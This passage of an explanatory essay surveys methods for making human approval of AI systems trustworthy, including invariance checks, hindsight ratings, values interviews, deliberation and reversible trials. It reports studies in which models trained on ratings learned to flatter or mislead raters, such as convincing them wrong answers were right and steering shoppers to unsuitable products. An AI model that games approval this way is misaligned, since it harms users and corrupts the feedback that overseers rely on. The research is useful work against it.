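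These experiments involved no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce much more harm, so the experiments did not properly test the prediction that systems that plan further ahead will influence people more. In a study from the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human raters and found that training a model on the raters' judgments could make it better at convincing them that wrong answers were right.

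Later evidence from AI companies is mixed. Users' ratings may have helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattering, but Anthropic's preference model did not favour disempowering replies.

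## Procedures for making approval more reliable

A developer who distrusts thumbs-up ratings can ask people what they think in more reliable ways, such as varying the question or waiting until they have seen the consequences. Each procedure corrects some errors but not others, so she has to know which error she is worried about.

### Asking the same thing in several ways

An invariance check asks for the same judgement under conditions that shouldn't affect it. Ghafouri and colleagues match different checks to different problems. Someone who rates the same item very differently a month later may have had no opinion about it. If her rating changes between equivalent wordings, she probably formed it on the spot. If it changes with the order of the options, she may be choosing whatever lets her finish quickly. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight answers that reflect no opinion,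 but they would keep some unstable answers, because a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A that is worth recording.

Raters can answer consistently and still understand a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Each could repeat the same ratings every time, but their average wouldn't measure anything in particular. An evaluator can detect this only by examining how people understood the word.

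She also needs to know how often answers change when the question stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. If such departures are independent, two answers to the same question will disagree about 11% to 32% of the time. So if 15% of users change their answer when the wording changes, the wording may not be the cause. As a control, a company should ask the same people a question twice in the same words.

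Some changes in people's answers are improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Someone who has thought harder about kidney allocation and someone who is tired can give the same pattern of answers, so the evaluator has to ask people why their answers changed.

### An AI-run social calendar

Suppose the translator's company plans a service in which its AI system runs customers' social lives by choosing whom they meet, making the arrangements and declining other invitations. The company surveys freelancers who have never used the service, giving each version of the question to a separate group of 400. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 percentage points between two groups. The figures are invented.

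| What varies | Easier version | Approve | Harder version | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imagine you have had the service for two years. Would you keep it? | 66% | Would you start using it? | 48% |
| Wording | It "takes care of organising your social life" | 61% | It "decides who you spend time with" | 47% |
| Source | Doesn't mention who chooses the people | 63% | Says that an AI system chooses them | 50% |
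| Whose life | Would it be good for a stranger? | 70% | Would it be good for you? | 52% |

All of these questions describe the service truthfully, so the company could honestly publish any figure from 47% to 70%. To choose one, it needs to know what caused each gap.

To test the effect of the starting point, the company adds a version promising that customers who leave will stay in touch with everyone they met through the service. In this version, only 51% would keep the service. Most of the extra support had come from people who didn't want to lose the friends they imagined having made. Keeping friends is a good reason for existing customers to stay but not a reason for anyone to join, so the company should use the 48% figure when it considers new customers.

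To check the effect of wording, the company shows people both descriptions along with a sample week. Approval is 54% if the pleasant description comes first and 52% if it comes second. Each description had apparently drawn attention to something the other left out, and the fuller description gives the better figure. If a large gap remained, the company should report both results, because people's reactions to the service really would conflict.

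Customers of this service have good reason to care who chooses their friends, so the company should use the 50% approval rate it gets when customers know the source. It could hide the source if it only wanted to learn whether people liked the restaurants the system had picked.

Finally, when it describes a stranger who has a partner and several old friends, approval falls from 70% to 55%, probably because people had been picturing someone with little to lose.

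After these follow-ups, every figure is between 48% and 55%. The company has a case for offering the service to people who ask for it, but not for switching it on by default. It shouldn't average the original answers, such as the 66% who would stay and the 48% who would join, because people who differ for a relevant reason are answering different questions.

Suppose instead that about 80% had approved in every version. The company could then rule out large effects from these four influences, but it still wouldn't know whether the service was good for people. In the earlier model of framing, anyone who says yes to an unfavourable wording would also say yes to a favourable one. A yes to both is therefore no stronger evidence than a yes to the unfavourable wording alone, which fell well short of certification. Consistent approval can also be mistaken, since a fully converted conspiracy theorist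 would approve of his theories in every version.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Varying the question doesn't help people who have been given false information. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution may be delighted with the advice until she gets the television home. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to correct this by training chatbots on ratings given after the outcome.

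The chatbots advised customers who were choosing among three products and couldn't see the products' features for themselves. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as whether the customer's purchase had the feature she needed. Language models also played the customers and gave the ratings used in training.

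Liang and colleagues then scored how much the advice benefited customers. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. In one set of simulations, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight training lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the average benefit to 0.18.

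They also tested a pair of chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each version.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned products | 64% | 23% |

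A company that looked only at the first row would have thought the chatbots equally good. People's immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot were correlated with how much they benefited, but there was no detectable correlation for the other chatbot.

The method works because a chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by making the customer optimistic. The simulation doesn't need to be very accurate. When the small model behind the chatbot simulated the outcomes itself, the average benefit was still 0.12. But shopping is an easy case, because each customer had a stated requirement that a product either met or didn't.

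Deciding how long to wait is harder in other settings. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator looks *N* steps ahead, her estimate of the difference in value between two ways of behaving is wrong by at most:

**γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)**

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, a whole future is worth at most 10. The error could be as large as 3.1 after ten steps, but it is below 0.05 after fifty. This is reassuring only if distant consequences matter less. If the translator will miss her old friends most when she is seventy, the formula gives that loss less weight than it would if the loss came sooner.

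The proof also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. If the assistant has changed them, real hindsight relies on her later judgement, and she may approve only because of the change. If the assistant has deceived her, hindsight helps only when events expose the deception. A buyer misled about a television's resolution will find out when she uses it, but events may never disprove a delusion that the neighbours are spying.

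*Simulated* hindsight has an advantage here because the company could show the translator a realistic account of her life in three years, including her rusty skills and lost friends, before she starts using the assistant. She would know more about the consequences but would still judge them by her present standards, so she might turn down a life she would later have good reasons to value. Her answer would also depend on who wrote the account, and a system trained to win her approval could make that life sound very attractive. The company should therefore use a separate forecaster and compare its past predictions with what happened to real customers.

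### Asking what people value

A person's choice doesn't show why she made it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect the reasons directly. They define values as the things a person attends to in a choice because she considers attending to them part of living well. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend checks whether it is open and may also consider whether they can talk intimately there. The chance to talk intimately might be one of her values, but the opening hours are not.

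A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person considered how an AI system should respond to one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about their own choices and what they had focused on when making them. It then wrote a "values card" for them to edit, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

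GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. One value rose towards the top of the abortion graph under this method but not in a simple count of votes. It was the value that women who had considered or had an abortion mentioned most often, so the graph may be able to pick up experience that most voters lack.

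Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. This is a good result for a process that covers abortion and takes about 15 minutes. But participants were also approving a procedure in the moment. The study didn't train a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether they liked how such a model behaved.

A bigger concern is that GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, and it wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. A reversal design could test this by having GPT-4 tell the same story backwards. If participants thought the person had become wiser in both directions, their votes would reflect the writing rather than the change.

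The cards need checking too, because people often defend choices they never made. A researcher could change one line on a finished card and see whether its owner objected. Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose, which makes it harder to invent reasons to fit the choice. The design of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) could be used to test the interviewer's influence. Participants judged moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with a language model programmed to favour one moral outlook, and later judged them alone again. If similar people ended up with different cards after talking to interviewers with opposite outlooks, some of the values on the cards would be coming from the interviews.

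*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made the moral graph part of a larger programme. They want AI systems, and the companies and markets around them, to use "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. A bare preference for career over friends looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure, but a thick model should distinguish the two. If a user says she wants to be healthy, an assistant with such a model might find out that she wants to enjoy moving about, when it might otherwise have aimed only for better blood test results.

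Edelman and colleagues also propose a way to tell moral growth from manipulation. A new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains how to balance two values that conflict. Suppose the translator used to answer every message at once and now thinks that being a good friend means turning up when it matters. She can say what her old value missed. If she has merely stopped expecting much from friends, she will find it harder to say what the old value missed. But the conspiracy theorist will also say that his new outlook corrects an error, so someone still has to check the facts. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

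### Whether discussion steadies opinions or only aligns them

People could also work out their values by talking to each other. Discussion may give them better reasons, or it may just move their views towards those of the rest of the group.

In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled separate small groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Discussion made members' private opinions more alike within each group but widened the gap between the two cities. A researcher who had studied only Boulder might have wrongly concluded that discussion had revealed what reasonable people believe.

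Better-organised discussion seems to avoid much of this. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and talks in mixed groups led by moderators. Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022) examined 21 of these polls and found that groups did not routinely become more uniform or more extreme. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found that participants came closer to agreeing on what they disagreed about. For example, they might still differ over how much to spend on public transport, but more of them would rank the options along the same scale from least to most. The effect was strongest on issues that had received little public attention.

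None of this directly shows that individual opinions became more stable. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people again weeks later, in different wordings, and compare their answers with those of people who had only read the material. They should also run several groups that start from different positions, since the groups in the auction of unpleasant sounds converged on different prices. If such groups reach similar conclusions about an AI service, their agreement is much better evidence than unanimity within one group.

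### Trials and exits

Other safeguards rely less on what people say. In a reversible trial, a company gives a service to one randomly chosen group and not another, and later swaps the groups. The trial has to continue after the novelty wears off, which took weeks with the befriending AI systems. The company would also need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the benefit of leaving Facebook for a month. The translator can try a month without her assistant, but she will only notice large effects.

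A trial is reversible only if people can get back what they had. The translator could switch off her assistant and still have rusty skills and two friends she no longer knows how to approach. The company could guard against this from the beginning by leaving her some of the translating and prompting her to write to old friends herself. But the photography students who could still swap their prints liked them less, so a company that made leaving easier might see satisfaction fall even if its customers were better off.

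When leaving is easy, staying is also better evidence that people benefit. Suppose a service benefits half of its customers and harms the other half, and 95% of those who benefit keep it. If leaving is easy and only 40% of the harmed customers stay, learning that a customer has stayed raises the probability that the service benefits her from 50% to about 70%. If leaving is so hard that 90% of the harmed customers stay, the probability rises to only 51%. Leaving has to be possible in practice, which it may not be if a customer's friends make all their plans through the service. The company could test for this by letting groups of friends leave together.

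Independent measures can show harms that customers don't report. The company could count how often the translator sees people without the assistant's help, or test whether she can still translate a difficult contract. It should keep at least one measure out of both the system's training and staff bonuses, because a system trained to raise a measure can learn to do so without helping anyone. The same problem affects a proposal by Edelman and colleagues, in which AI-run intermediaries would pay companies according to how much their customers flourish. Companies would earn more by benefiting customers, but also by exploiting weaknesses in the assessment.

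### Aiming at flourishing

If approval is so hard to interpret, developers could aim directly at wellbeing. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also help people flourish. It points out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, so a system that satisfies their preferences can leave them worse off.

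Their account of flourishing includes happiness, satisfied desires, goods such as friendship and knowledge, and virtues such as courage, without choosing a single theory of wellbeing. To measure it, they recommend following users over time to see whether an AI system helps them grow or makes them dependent. They also suggest early signs, since such studies are slow. These include whether a user feels more capable and is learning to do the task without help. By that standard, an assistant that helped the translator with a difficult contract and left her better able to handle the next would do better than one that simply translated it. The paper proposes a research programme and has no results yet showing that systems built this way improve anyone's life.

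The main objection is that this is paternalistic. A system that aims at people's flourishing has to use some idea of what flourishing is, and it may push them towards that idea while they believe it is just being helpful. Suppose the translator wants to spend her evenings talking to the assistant, but it keeps steering her towards a choir because people with more friends tend to live better. She may know that choirs are good for people and still prefer the conversation. Barnes's warning against dismissing contented people's testimony applies even more strongly to a system that acts on the dismissal.

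Laukkonen and colleagues reply that users should decide what the system pursues, and that anyone who wants a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one. They distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from goals that others define or enforce for her. Under this distinction, the assistant may remind the translator about the choir if she has asked for help seeing more people. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many communities and institutions to shape AI systems, so that no single company's idea of a good life becomes the default for everyone.

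This is a good answer to the complaint that the system has no right to interfere, but it relies on approval again. The translator's consent permits the assistant to encourage her, but it doesn't show that her goal is good for her. She may also have chosen that goal after three years with an assistant that influenced what she wants. And if she now says she would rather stay in, someone has to decide whether she has changed her mind or is having the kind of evening she once asked for help with.

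The company can avoid part of this problem by using its measures to inform her rather than steer her. It could tell her that customers who switched off the social suggestions for a month saw more of their old friends, and offer her the same trial. If she tries it and then goes back to the assistant, the company should let her. It should still record how her friendships and her translating fared during the month, because the results bear on whether to recommend the service to the next freelancer.
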